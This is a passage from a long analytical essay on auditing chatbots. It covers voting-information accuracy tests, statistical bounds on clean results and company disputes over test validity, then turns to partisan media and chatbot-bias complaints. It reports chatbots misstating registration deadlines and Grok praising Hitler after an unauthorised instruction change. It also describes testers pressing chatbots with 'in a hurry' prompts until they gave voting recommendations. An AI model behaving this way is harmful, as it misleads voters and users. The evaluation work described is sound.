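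The counts may be more useful in these cases than they were in January. *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (Blair and Lewis, 2026) reports that Virginia is asking for up to $2,500 per violation, so the court may have to decide how many violations there were. The court can't get that number from CCDH's total alone, because the total covers the whole world. Virginia also accuses the companies of misleading its residents about Grok's safeguards, so a violation might be a deceived customer rather than an image. The state can demand X's own records, which should give a better count of either.

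### What private chatbots would have to disclose

Even this public count depended on access that X could restrict. X had already sued CCDH over an earlier study of hate speech. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, says X blocked research into sexualised images on the platform by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated systems.

Outsiders can't list the private conversations that people have with ChatGPT or Grok's app, so they can't sample them at random. They also don't know how many conversations there are, so they can't scale up a result to the total. Shared or leaked conversations, such as the 2,000 that AI Forensics analysed, don't solve this, because people share unusual conversations more readily than dull ones.

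For an outsider to make a similar estimate, a company would have to disclose how many conversations or images its product generated in a given period, broken down by country and by whether it believed the user was a child. It would also have to let them draw a random sample from the complete records, including refusals and anything users had since deleted. The outsider would need to know when the company changed the model or its safeguards, and how often any software used to sort the sample made mistakes.

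The company could allow outside scrutiny without publishing anyone's conversations. It could remove names and let approved researchers work inside a closed system, or apply the researchers' definitions to its own records while an auditor checked the sampling and some of the labels. Removing names would not be enough for images, because a face can identify someone.

Measuring rare failures would require very large samples. If one conversation in 10,000 contained a dangerous reply, a sample of 20,000 would contain about two, far too few for a useful estimate. A sample of a million would contain about 100, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 20% either way. Software would have to sort the conversations first, and if it wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones, people would have about 10,000 false alarms to check.

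Suspected images of child abuse are a further difficulty because researchers in many countries can't legally possess them. CCDH took steps to avoid viewing such material even on a public site. The police or an authorised hotline would have to count any such images that are private.

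## Tests of chatbot answers on voting and news

Chatbot answers about voting rules leave less room for dispute than the replies CCDH judged for harm, because anyone can look up the correct answer, such as the date registration closes in Michigan. Scorers can still disagree about refusals and about answers that are true but incomplete. During 2026 several groups asked chatbots questions about voting and the news, and some did so daily. The companies mostly questioned whether the groups had tested the right product and asked realistic questions.

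### The seven-chatbot voting study

Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), an American non-profit, commissioned a test before the midterm elections of 3 November. Dewey Square Group, a consultancy, ran the test and by late October had collected 151,872 answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two features of Google Search, AI Overviews and AI Mode.

Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that the researchers took their questions word for word from Google's top autocomplete suggestions. They asked about every candidate in 63 close races for Congress and governor, and about the rules for voting. They also asked about attacks on Democratic candidates in ten of the races.

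In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or misstated a fact. The researchers judged that 5.9% of the answers could mislead a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. More than half of the errors were therefore unlikely to prevent anyone from voting.

Error rates varied widely around the average. Gardner reports error rates on voting questions of about a third for Claude, a quarter for Copilot and a tenth for ChatGPT. If each product supplied the same number of answers, the other four must have averaged about 7%. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones, a particularly serious error because voters who relied on them could have missed their chance to register.

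These percentages are less precise than the figure of 151,872 answers suggests, because they come from the October sample, and Gardner's announcement doesn't give that sample's size. If the sample contained 100 voting answers from Claude, for instance, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 43%.

Taking the questions from autocomplete was a good choice, because the researchers could not pick the ones a chatbot was most likely to answer badly. But people probably give a chatbot more detail than they type into a search box. The researchers also asked four of the questions in Spanish, and 32% of the voting answers were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% in English.

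IFPG found a clear factual error in 5.1% of answers across all its questions. Researchers at Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The two groups tested different products with different questions, so neither rate applies to chatbots in general.

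### Did IFPG test the Claude that voters use?

Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that IFPG had done part of its research through the API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG replied that it had separately compared Claude's API and web answers and found them comparable. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the NPR story that reported both statements.

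*Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, published by Proof News, describes a 2024 test in which more than 40 election officials and other experts put 26 questions to five models through developers' interfaces. They rated half of the answers inaccurate. Meta's Llama 2 invented a service called "Vote by Text" for Californians. Meta made a similar objection to this test, the Las Vegas Sun reported, saying that Llama 2 was "a model for developers". This was a fair point about what voters were likely to see, although a developer could have built a voting service on the same model.

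The same question can produce different answers on Claude's website and through the API. On the website, Anthropic adds default instructions, and the site may search the web or filter the reply. A program that uses the API gets only the features its programmer has switched on. *AI and Elections* (2026), a study by the American pro-democracy non-profit States United, reports that Claude's own app also displays a banner on election questions, directing users to a nonpartisan service called TurboVote. The banner is separate from the generated text, so a tester who collects only the text through the API would miss it. It would give voters a better place to check a deadline, though it would not correct a wrong one in the answer.

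IFPG's reply is plausible, but it relies on an internal comparison that readers can't check, as companies' replies often do. The group could have published the paired answers. Anthropic's objection is also incomplete, because the possibility that safeguards "may" have been inactive doesn't show that the website gets deadlines right. Either side could settle the matter by putting the same questions to both versions on the same day and having someone score the answers without knowing which version produced them. If the error rate is near one in three, about 170 independent questions per version would be enough to estimate the difference in error rates to within ten percentage points.

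CCDH found ChatGPT's app more dangerous than its API, while the Canadian auditors found the app safer, so nobody can assume which will be safer.

NPR reporters posed as three New York voters and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first, but after two or three prompts, often including a remark that the user was "in a hurry", four gave lists of candidates to the liberal voter and the conservative voter. OpenAI objected that the test "intentionally seeks to elicit a particular response" and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT.

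Anthropic responded that, in a sample from one week in September, about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude included requests for advice on whom or what to vote for. This figure helps put NPR's result in proportion, and tests of chatbots with simulated teenagers lacked a similar one. But outsiders can't check it, and it doesn't cover people who ask when or where to vote, so it doesn't refute the 13.9% figure.

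### Foreign propaganda and the definition of failure

Chatbots did better in an August test by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites. NewsGuard's researchers wrote 30 questions based on false claims that China, Iran and Russia had promoted between December 2025 and July 2026. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. NPR put the questions to six chatbots and four search engines.

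NPR tested how well chatbots and search engines spotted foreign propaganda (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time and failed to challenge them in 12 of 180 answers, or 6.7%. The search engines failed 18 times out of 120, or 15%, even though NPR counted a failure only when the relevant links on the first page gave only false information. The AI summaries above the search results failed more often than the links. Google's summaries were mostly right, but Bing's appeared for fewer than half of the questions and failed on most of those.

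These figures leave out nearly a fifth of the chatbots' answers, which presumably challenged the claim in part without debunking it. Counting those answers as failures would raise NPR's failure rate from 7% to about 24%. Two weeks earlier, Lin and Blachez (2026) had reported in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* that ten Western chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 24% of the time. The tests used different questions, so the match may be partly luck, but a reader who saw only the published 7% and 24% would think the results disagreed.

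The way refusals are counted can reverse a trend. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that ten leading AI tools repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year before. But the tools had often declined to answer in 2024, and NewsGuard explained that the failure rate fell from 49% to 35% if refusals count as failures. The headline uses the first, more alarming count, which suits readers worried about chatbots spreading lies. The second is more useful to readers who want chatbots to correct false claims.

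Google said that many of the answers classed as failures gave useful context and links, and that the questions were "rare" rather than representative. The first claim is easy to check by reading the answers. Google is right about the questions, but new propaganda is rare almost by definition, and NPR was testing whether the products could recognise it.

The comparison with search engines is less certain than it looks, because all 300 results came from only 30 questions. Several chatbots can repeat the same false claim if nobody has debunked it online. Abu-Fadel describes research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others in which models rejected 93% of false narratives that a certified fact-checker had addressed, but only 76% of the rest. Results in English may not carry over to other languages. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and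 Blachez, 2026) reports that in a July audit using ten pro-China claims, chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English.

### Asking the same questions every day

NPR's test covered one period, while Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. For the project's first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact staff scored repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. Some questions were simple and factual, and others concerned contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

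The scorers checked whether the facts were right and current, whether the chatbot cited good sources and admitted uncertainty, and whether it handled democratic questions in a balanced way. They also scored consistency, meaning whether a chatbot gave materially the same answer over time and when they reworded the question.

Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive civic questions. But some chatbots gave old figures as current, or described rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Full Fact found clear failures of consistency in only a handful of cases, although the report's title suggests that answers changed all the time. In one case, a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Even a few such cases are a problem for one-off tests, because a group that happened to ask on the wrong day would publish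 the opposite finding.

Daily testing can show that an answer changed, but not whether chance, an unannounced update or new material on the web caused the change. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) describe their system, AI Watchman, which asks models questions on hundreds of topics every week. In September 2025, while Texas legislators were debating a bill on abortion medication, GPT-5 refused more of the system's questions about abortion. A week later the refusal rate was back to normal. Metaxa and Engler suspect that company decisions may explain such episodes, but acknowledge that their data can't prove it.

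News events can also change chatbots' answers. Fortune (2025) reported on a study of chatbots during the 2024 presidential election, in which the traits that models associated with Joe Biden and Kamala Harris shifted after she replaced him as the candidate. These researchers also declined to claim a cause. A monitoring group can help separate the effects of news from those of model updates by including questions whose answers should never change. If those answers change on the same day as the others, a model update is a better explanation than the news.

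### What a clean result proves

If a chatbot gets a fraction *p* of answers wrong, the chance that *n* independent prompts all produce correct answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A group therefore needs 299 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one wrong answer when the error rate is 1%, about twice as many as when it is 2%. ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, put 400 prompts to each model in its own voting test. If those prompts were independent, the chance of seeing at least one wrong answer at a 1% error rate would be 98%.

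The same formula gives the highest fault rate that is still reasonably compatible with finding no faults. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives an upper 95% bound of about 3/*n*. A group that finds no faults in 300 prompts therefore cannot rule out, at that confidence level, a fault rate of up to about 1%.

In the autumn of 2025, States United found factual errors in 6.9% of Google AI's answers to basic voting questions and 8.2% of ChatGPT's. In January and February 2026, it collected 402 more answers and found no errors. By the formula, the true error rate should be below about 0.75%.

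That bound is too low. At least 79 of the 402 answers were bare lists of links, with no text that could be wrong, and leaving them out raises the bound to 0.9%. More importantly, the 402 answers came from only about 30 distinct questions, counting each state separately. If a chatbot nearly always answers a given question in the same way, States United effectively tested only about 30 answers, and 30 error-free answers are consistent with an error rate of almost 10%.

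A rough formula estimates this loss. If a group asks each question *m* times and collects *n* answers in total, those answers are worth about *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. Here *ρ* measures how alike the scores for repeated answers to one question are, from 0 (no more alike than scores for different questions) to 1 (always the same). For example, asking one chatbot the same 22 questions every day for 70 days produces 1,540 answers. If *ρ* is 0.8, they are worth about 27 independent answers for estimating an overall error rate.

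The repeats are still useful for finding intermittent faults. If a chatbot gets a question wrong on a random 5% of days, asking it once a day for 70 days has a 97% chance of catching the fault. If the fault occurs on only 1% of days, the chance is about 50%.

A model update also reduces the sample. If a company replaces the model halfway through a test of 300 prompts that finds no errors, the group has only 150 answers from the new version, and the upper bound on that version's error rate is 2% rather than 1%. A group that doesn't know about the update will report 1%.

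No formula can correct for hand-picked questions. The bound applies only to the kind of question the group asked, so 300 error-free answers about registration deadlines don't show whether a chatbot lists candidates correctly. States United was careful to limit its count of zero to factual errors. It reported separately that ChatGPT had left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor.

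### Reproducing a finding and checking the repair

To reproduce the wrong Michigan deadline, Anthropic's engineers would need the exact question, the full reply, and the date and time. They would also need to know which product the tester used, where the tester appeared to be, and whether the account had any memory of earlier conversations. For an API test, they would need to know the model's name, any instructions sent with the question, and whether web search was on. In *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, Hsu describes researchers who are still working out how to analyse differences between users' answers rigorously.

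They also need the answer that the scorer treated as correct, with its source, since the scorer may have been wrong. They need the number of attempts too, because if a bad reply is rare, an engineer who tries the question five times will probably not see it and may decide that the group made a mistake. A group has to save all this at the time because, as Metaxa and Engler point out, researchers can't find out what a chatbot would have answered last week.

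Full Fact published its questions and model answers in an appendix, which makes its findings easy to check but also lets a company fix only those 22 answers. Full Fact plans further reports over the next year and should keep some comparable questions secret. Comparing results on the two sets would show whether a company had improved its model more broadly or only corrected the published answers.

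Two companies told NPR they had changed their chatbots, though it is unclear whether the voting study prompted either change. Microsoft said it had "made improvements" to how Copilot answers questions about elections. Anthropic said it had updated the default instructions on Claude's website, but to improve how Claude handles requests for voting advice, the subject of NPR's own test, not its accuracy on deadlines. IFPG's October figures cover error rates at only one point in time, so they can't show whether either change improved accuracy. IFPG also announced two further sets of questions, but these were about election integrity and the results, so they would not have tested the changes either. NPR published the companies' statements the day before the election, too late for a corrected registration deadline to help most voters.

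In August, Full Fact (2026) reported that several models had given it misinformation about fake content and false claims both before and after it had published fact-checks on them. Publishing a fact-check therefore does not reliably correct chatbots. This is compatible with Wack's finding that models do better on claims that fact-checkers have covered, since other news outlets may also have debunked those claims.

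States United has the clearest before-and-after figures, but they don't show that its work caused the improvement. It changed the mix of questions and states between rounds, and around 2 February, during the second round, Google began replacing written answers to election questions with lists of links. When States United asked Google's AI why, the reply mentioned making AI search easier to monetise. The group took this as acknowledging a commercial motive, but a chatbot's account of its maker's decisions is no better evidence than Grok's apology was.

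The change removed the risk of a wrong date in Google's own text, but it also removed the advice that had come with the links. Google's written answers had mentioned an official state election website 55.6% of the time, while the lists of links never recommended one. A retest that counted only factual errors would have shown an improvement.

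## Partisan complaints, from broadcast content to chatbot bias

Anyone can check a stated voter registration deadline against the official one, whichever party they support. There is no official answer to whether a television joke is indecent or a chatbot is unfair to conservatives, so people who complain about such things can easily apply a standard to one side only. Partisan capture happens when a group uses its monitoring to advance one political side, or when officials act only on the complaints that suit their own side. A particular complaint can still be true even if the group making it has partisan motives.

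### Who complained about indecency

American broadcasters may not air indecent material when children are likely to be in the audience, and the FCC relies mostly on complaints to find violations. Crawford (2004), in *Breasts, butts, backs....oh my!*, reported that the agency received roughly 200,000 complaints in 2003 and more than a million in 2004. Its penalties rose from $440,000 to nearly $8 million over the same period.

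Nearly all the complaints that suggested the public had lost patience came through one group, the Parents Television Council, according to the trade journal *Mediaweek*. The conservative activist Brent Bozell had founded the group in 1995. Reason's *Data* (2006) gives the group's share as 99.8% in 2003 and 99.9% in 2004, excluding about 530,000 complaints about Janet Jackson's bare breast at the Super Bowl. The group's staff watched prime-time television and e-mailed alerts to nearly a million members, who could file an almost entirely prefilled complaint form with a few clicks.

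The FCC had also changed how it counted indecency complaints. In *Questions about FCC Indecency Numbers* (Technology Liberation Front, 2005), Adam Thierer, a free-market policy analyst, describes two changes. From July 2003, the agency counted every computer-generated message as a separate complaint instead of counting a whole campaign as one. From early 2004, it also counted a message once for each FCC office that received it. It made neither change for other kinds of complaint.

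Duplicate counting may explain a gap in the 2004 complaint figures. In October, TVWeek's *PTC E-Mails Generate Results* (2004) credited the group with more than 100,000 complaints that year, but by December the FCC had counted at least 470,000 unrelated to the Super Bowl. A gap of that size would be expected if the FCC counted a message to five offices as five complaints, though the October figure may simply have been too low.

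The Parents Television Council believed that the FCC was undercounting complaints and asked Congress to investigate. *Watchdog Group Submits FCC Complaint* (Halonen, 2004) quotes Bozell as saying that when a million people complain together, "it's not one person complaining, it's 1 million people complaining". He had a point, because somebody who clicks on a form may be as sincere as somebody who writes a letter. The United Church of Christ had organised its complaints too.

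Still, a total like this mostly measures how many people a group can mobilise. It is weak evidence of the "contemporary community standards" on which the FCC's indecency test partly depends, because people who answer an e-mail alert are not a representative sample of the community, and many may not have seen the programme. In *Shall Those Who Live by FCC Indecency Complaints*, the law professor Adam Candeub treats the process as political signalling, in which conservative groups complain to show their strength and politicians fine broadcasters to show their loyalty.

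A small number of complaints doesn't prove that a programme was acceptable, either. The Supreme Court's leading case on broadcast indecency, about George Carlin's "Filthy Words" monologue, began with a single complaint.

In October 2004 the FCC proposed to fine 169 Fox stations a total of $1.18 million for an episode of *Married by America*, citing 159 complaints. RBR's *Blogger uncovers molehill under Fox's mountainous fine* reports that when the blogger Jeff Jarvis asked to see them, he found only 90, and that just three people had written their own letters. The FCC later cut the penalty to $91,000 and fined only the 13 stations in places where somebody had complained, according to Next TV's *FCC Fines 13 Fox Stations for 2003 Episode of Married by America*.

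The campaign was much better at getting officials' attention than at proving that programmes were illegal. Next TV's *FCC Denies Three-Dozen Smut Complaints* reports that the agency threw out 36 of the group's complaints about programmes such as *Friends* and *The Simpsons*. In 2013 the agency said it had dismissed more than a million other complaints, or 70% of its backlog, according to Next TV's *PTC Outraged By FCC's 'Egregious' Approach to Indecency Enforcement*.

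### The rival media monitors

Supporters of both parties have monitored the news for political advantage. In 1963 and 1964, people working with the Democratic Party listened to conservative radio programmes and used the Fairness Doctrine to demand free airtime to reply. Bill Ruder, a former Kennedy administration official, later admitted that they had hoped to make the programmes too expensive for stations to carry.

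Reed Irvine, an economist at the Federal Reserve, founded Accuracy in Media in 1969 because he thought the news leaned left. The group complained to the FCC that a 1972 NBC documentary, *Pensions: The Broken Promise*, showed only the failures of private pension schemes. The FCC agreed, but in 1974 an appeals court sided with NBC. Whether the programme was one-sided depended on how its subject was described, and the court left that choice to the broadcaster. The judges thought NBC could reasonably say that the subject was abuses in some schemes rather than the merits of private pensions in general.

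FAIR, which Jeff Cohen founded in 1986, criticises the news from the left. Its best-known early study counted the guests on ABC's *Nightline* and found that they were overwhelmingly white, male and from the establishment, with Henry Kissinger and Alexander Haig among the most frequent. Bozell started the Media Research Center in 1987, before he founded the Parents Television Council. The center's mission, according to NewsBusters' *FCC*, includes defending "America's founding principles and Judeo-Christian values". David Brock, a former conservative journalist, founded Media Matters in 2004 to monitor conservative media. X has since sued the group, and the FTC has investigated it.

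These groups record broadcasts, transcribe them and tally their content, much as Everett Parker's volunteers did in Jackson. Their quotations are usually easy to check, but their totals are harder to interpret, because a count of hostile remarks or conservative guests shows bias only if one knows what a fair count would be. In 2025 the Media Research Center judged 92% of the evaluative statements about President Trump on the evening news to be negative. A president who is doing badly should get more bad coverage than good, but people disagree about how Trump is doing. FAIR's count of *Nightline* guests has the same problem, since Republicans held the White House throughout the study and a programme that interviews officials would have interviewed many of them.

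Sincere monitors can also disagree about which way the same broadcast is biased. In 1985 the psychologists Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed students news reports on a massacre in Beirut. Pro-Israeli students thought the reports were biased against Israel, while pro-Arab students thought they were biased in its favour.

### Four complaints and a new FCC chairman

During the 2024 election campaign, the Center for American Rights, a conservative law firm that calls itself nonpartisan, complained to the FCC about stations owned by ABC, CBS and NBC. A left-leaning group, the Media and Democracy Project, had been opposing the licence renewal of a Fox station since 2023. On 16 January 2025, four days before President Trump took office, the FCC's Democratic chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, closed all four cases. Her successor, Brendan Carr, revived three of them within a week.

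| Station | Complaint | Rosenworcel | Carr |
|---|---|---|---|
| WPVI, Philadelphia (ABC) | Moderators favoured Kamala Harris in the presidential debate | Dismissed | Revived |
| WCBS, New York (CBS) | *60 Minutes* edited an interview with Harris misleadingly | Dismissed | Revived |
| WNBC, New York (NBC) | Harris appeared on *Saturday Night Live* without equal time for Trump | Dismissed | Revived |
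| WXTF, Philadelphia (Fox) | Its owner had knowingly broadcast lies about the 2020 election | Dismissed | Left closed |

Carr said that Rosenworcel had dismissed the three complaints prematurely and after an "insufficient investigation", according to Straight Arrow News' *Trump’s FCC chair resurrects election bias complaints against ABC, CBS, NBC*. The legal reason to treat Fox differently was that the false claims had aired mainly on Fox News, a cable channel that the FCC does not license, rather than on the Philadelphia station. But the Fox complaint was by far the strongest on the facts. A Delaware judge had already found that the claims about Dominion's voting machines were false, and Fox had paid the company $787.5 million.

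The three revived complaints were weaker. NBC had given Trump free airtime the day after Harris's appearance. The complaint against CBS relied on the FCC's news distortion policy. TechFreedom's *“Fake Polls,” News Distortion, Broadcast Hoaxes and the First Amendment* (2026) explains that a complainant must show that a station deliberately distorted a significant event, not just that it reported something inaccurate, and must have evidence from outside the broadcast that the station's owners or news managers were involved.

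CBS had used one part of Harris's answer on *60 Minutes* and another on *Face the Nation*. The Center wanted the full transcript (Michigan Public, 2025). The request had some basis, because evidence of an editor's intentions is usually inside the company, where complainants can't get it. Challengers to broadcast licences had the same difficulty in the 1970s. CBS handed over the transcript, and the FCC published it in February 2025. It showed that both excerpts came from the same answer. Broadcasters routinely shorten answers, and nobody produced evidence that CBS's managers had meant to deceive viewers.

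Communications Daily's *CAR, CBS and Others Rumble in News Distortion Filings* (2025) reports that commenters "from all over the political spectrum" condemned the proceeding. The Center wanted the FCC to go further and treat "the deeper disease" of bias at CBS by using the sale of its parent company, Paramount, which needed the FCC's approval. In July 2025 Paramount paid $16 million to settle a separate lawsuit Trump had brought over the interview. Three weeks later the FCC approved the sale, after the buyer, Skydance, promised to appoint an ombudsman to hear complaints of bias. In *FCC Commissioner Gomez on Alarming Reports of Editorial Interference at 60 Minutes*, Anna Gomez, the agency's remaining Democrat, said the FCC had withheld approval "to extract sweeping concessions".

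Carr later said he had made no final decision on the CBS complaint, according to The New York Sun's *CBS News Is Not Out of the Woods Yet*. The Center therefore got much of what it wanted without anyone having to decide whether its complaint was justified.

Carr and the Center have sometimes appeared to act on each other's accusations. In April 2025 he suggested on X that NBC had distorted the news by describing Kilmar Abrego Garcia, whom the government had wrongly deported to El Salvador, as a "Maryland man". Within a week, according to the free speech group FIRE, the Center filed a complaint against all three networks, using Carr's post as a main source. Even if the two didn't coordinate, a regulator can't easily judge a complaint impartially when his own opinion is part of the evidence.

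### The review of ABC's licences

In April 2026 the FCC ordered ABC's eight stations to apply for license renewal years early, a day after Trump objected to remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel. The agency said it was investigating whether ABC had discriminated illegally in employment through its diversity policies. The Center and the Media Research Center both filed petitions to deny the renewals. On behalf of former FCC officials, Goodman, Lopez and colleagues (2026) opposed the petitions in *Opposition of Former Chairs, Commissioners, Chiefs of Staff, General Counsels*.

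ABC sued in August. Mills and Suhr (2026) argue in *Amicus Brief of the Center for American Rights*, which supports the FCC, that ABC was trying to stop the agency from hearing viewers' objections. They rely on the tradition that WLBT's challengers began, and cite the 1977 ruling in which Black residents of Richmond won a hearing about their local station's hiring. The argument has some merit. If a broadcaster has discriminated against white or male applicants, a conservative group has as much right to object as the United Church of Christ had.

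The timing made the official explanation hard to believe. The FCC had not demanded an early renewal in more than half a century. ABC's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) quotes Carr's comment on the order: "If you didn't take us seriously, now you should." He also said the review would consider ABC's decision not to broadcast a July presidential address live. ABC admits that the risk of retaliation led it to stream the address online, which it ordinarily would not have done.

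On 25 November Judge Loren AliKhan blocked the FCC's early review of ABC's licences. "This is not a close case," she wrote, as quoted by Kunzelman and Bedayn in *Judge blocks FCC push for early license review for ABC*. She refused ABC's broader request to forbid future threats because the company had not said what they might be. Reason's *A federal judge blocks the FCC's review of ABC's licenses* (2026) quotes her as saying the agency could enforce the law but could not "retaliate against or punish" broadcasters for disfavoured speech. She did not decide whether ABC's employment practices were lawful. Carr suggested soon afterwards that the FCC would appeal, according to the Vermont Association of Broadcasters' *This Week at the FCC* (2026).

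Carr has defended himself by pointing to Democrats. A letter of his, in files released to the press freedom group RCFP (2025), cites the petition against the Fox station, two House Democrats who wrote to AT&T in 2021 about misinformation on television, and Hispanic members of Congress who pressed the FCC to scrutinise the sale of a Miami radio station. These are fair examples of politicians pressuring broadcasters, but none of those members of Congress could take away a licence, and the FCC under Rosenworcel rejected the Fox petition.

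Some of Carr's opponents would rather have the FCC investigate conservative broadcasters too than end its news distortion policy. In March 2026 National Memo's *Shouldn't Brendan Carr's FCC Launch An Immediate Probe Of Fox News?* (2026) argued that he had to investigate Fox to show that he was not just punishing Trump's critics. That would be more consistent, but it would put more newsrooms under investigation. A group that includes FCC chairmen from the Reagan and Obama years wants to end the policy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Asked to Force FCC Action on News Distortion Policy* (2026). The FCC dismissed the group's petition.

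### Conservative complaints about chatbots

The Media Research Center now also monitors chatbots. One report by its technology project, MRC Free Speech America (2025), rates ChatGPT's answer to "What is a crisis pregnancy center?" the worst of five chatbots' answers. It also accuses ChatGPT of "leftist propaganda" for discussing transgender women when asked whether a woman could have a penis. In both cases the group's staff chose the question and judged the answer, and a single question with no liberal counterpart can't show that a model treats conservatives worse.

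The group doesn't always want neutrality either. In March 2026 MRC Free Speech America (2026) criticised Claude's "absurd fence-sitting" on a dispute involving Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, and complained that Gemini and Copilot had presented both sides. A company can't satisfy a critic who objects to one-sided answers on some questions and balanced answers on others unless it knows in advance which questions the critic thinks have an obvious answer.

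Officials have acted on evidence of this quality. In July 2025 Missouri's Republican attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded records from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI after a conservative website asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. Three chatbots put Trump last and one declined to rank anybody. Bailey suggested that the companies might be deceiving consumers. Missouri had no correct ranking to check the answers against, whereas Oregon, when it sued OpenAI, could compare ChatGPT with the company's promises about child safety. Bailey left office that September to join the FBI.

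On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It applies only to language models that federal agencies buy, and requires them to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order has a better factual basis than Bailey's letters. One of its examples is an image generator that changed the race and sex of historical figures, as Google's Gemini did in 2024. Google apologised and suspended the feature.

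A government can reasonably ask its suppliers for neutral software, but the order's only example of the "ideological dogmas" that models must not favour is diversity, equity and inclusion. The order also lets agencies charge a supplier the cost of removing a model that breaks the rules. In practice, the requirements are milder than the order's title suggests, because suppliers can largely comply by disclosing their models' instructions, specifications and test results. These disclosures would also help outside testers of any political persuasion.

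### Robby Starbuck and Meta

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who campaigns against companies' diversity programmes, sued Meta for defamation in April 2025 over its chatbot's false claim that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He said that Meta had known about the falsehood for months and had not properly fixed it. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, apologised publicly.

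The two sides settled in August, and Meta made Starbuck an adviser on ideological and political bias in its AI. They did not disclose whether Meta paid him. In a joint statement, they said Meta had already made "tremendous strides" on accuracy and bias, but they gave no measurements.

The chatbot's error was serious, but a false statement about one man does not show that it was biased against conservatives in general. Meta could have corrected the error, compensated Starbuck and hired a panel with varied politics to examine the wider question. By giving that job to one campaigner, Meta allowed both partisan and company capture. Starbuck could press for changes that suited his side, and Meta could use his approval to answer other conservatives. Neither has published a before-and-after test that would show whether either happened.

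### Evidence of a left-leaning slant

Better studies than the Media Research Center's support part of its case. In June 2026 Kevin Schaul of *The Washington Post* asked several leading models political questions written by researchers and classified the arguments in their answers. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* reports that the model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments on nearly every question and only right-leaning arguments on one. Even models marketed as conservative leaned left on average.

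The models had only about 30 words for each answer, which left little room for a second point of view. But the limit can't fully explain the one-sided answers, because Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides 93% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Gemini was also the only model to offer an argument for using the US military to conquer new territory. Some readers will call that balance and others will think a model should decline to make the case, so a high score for presenting both sides isn't necessarily good.

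Andrew Hall of the Stanford Graduate School of Business and his co-authors asked Americans to rate the slant of models' answers, so that the researchers did not have to decide what counted as left-wing. Users thought many of the answers leaned left. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, users found the answers less biased and better. A company can therefore change at least part of the slant with a simple instruction.

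Conservatives also cite the American Enterprise Institute's finding that models rate centre-left think tanks more highly than right-leaning ones. MRC Free Speech America (2025) quotes the institute's warning that models could influence "who is cited, invited, and funded". The institute is a right-leaning think tank, so it has an interest in the result, and one can't tell from the ratings alone whether they reflect political bias or real differences in the think tanks' work.

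### Evidence against Grok

Critics on the left have concentrated on Grok, and they have strong evidence from two incidents in 2025. In May the chatbot began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. In July it praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames. xAI blamed the first incident on an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and the second on a faulty update, and apologised for the second.

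A month later a coalition led by Public Citizen, a left-leaning consumer group, asked the White House budget office to bar Grok from federal agencies, arguing that the chatbot broke Trump's order on neutrality. Instead, the government agreed to a deal in September that let agencies use Grok for 42 cents. Officials did not publish a test showing that Grok met the order's standard, though they may have believed that xAI had fixed the problem.

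*The Washington Post*'s results suggest that Grok's politics are more mixed than either side's complaints imply. It leaned left on many subjects but gave only right-leaning arguments on transgender rights, a subject on which Elon Musk has strong public views. The Decoder thinks somebody deliberately changed Grok's answers on transgender rights, which is plausible but unproven.

The left's and the right's complaints can both be true. Most models may lean mildly left because of the text and human ratings that companies use to train them, while one owner pushes his model to the right on subjects he cares about. The general slant probably affects more conversations, but an owner's deliberate change is harder for users to anticipate and can happen overnight.

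### Mirrored prompts

In a mirrored-prompt test, a tester makes the same request of a model from each side of an issue. The tester might ask for one essay supporting stricter gun laws and another supporting looser ones, in otherwise identical words, and then compare the responses for length, quality, warnings and refusals. The essays don't have to be correct, because the tester is looking for differences between them.

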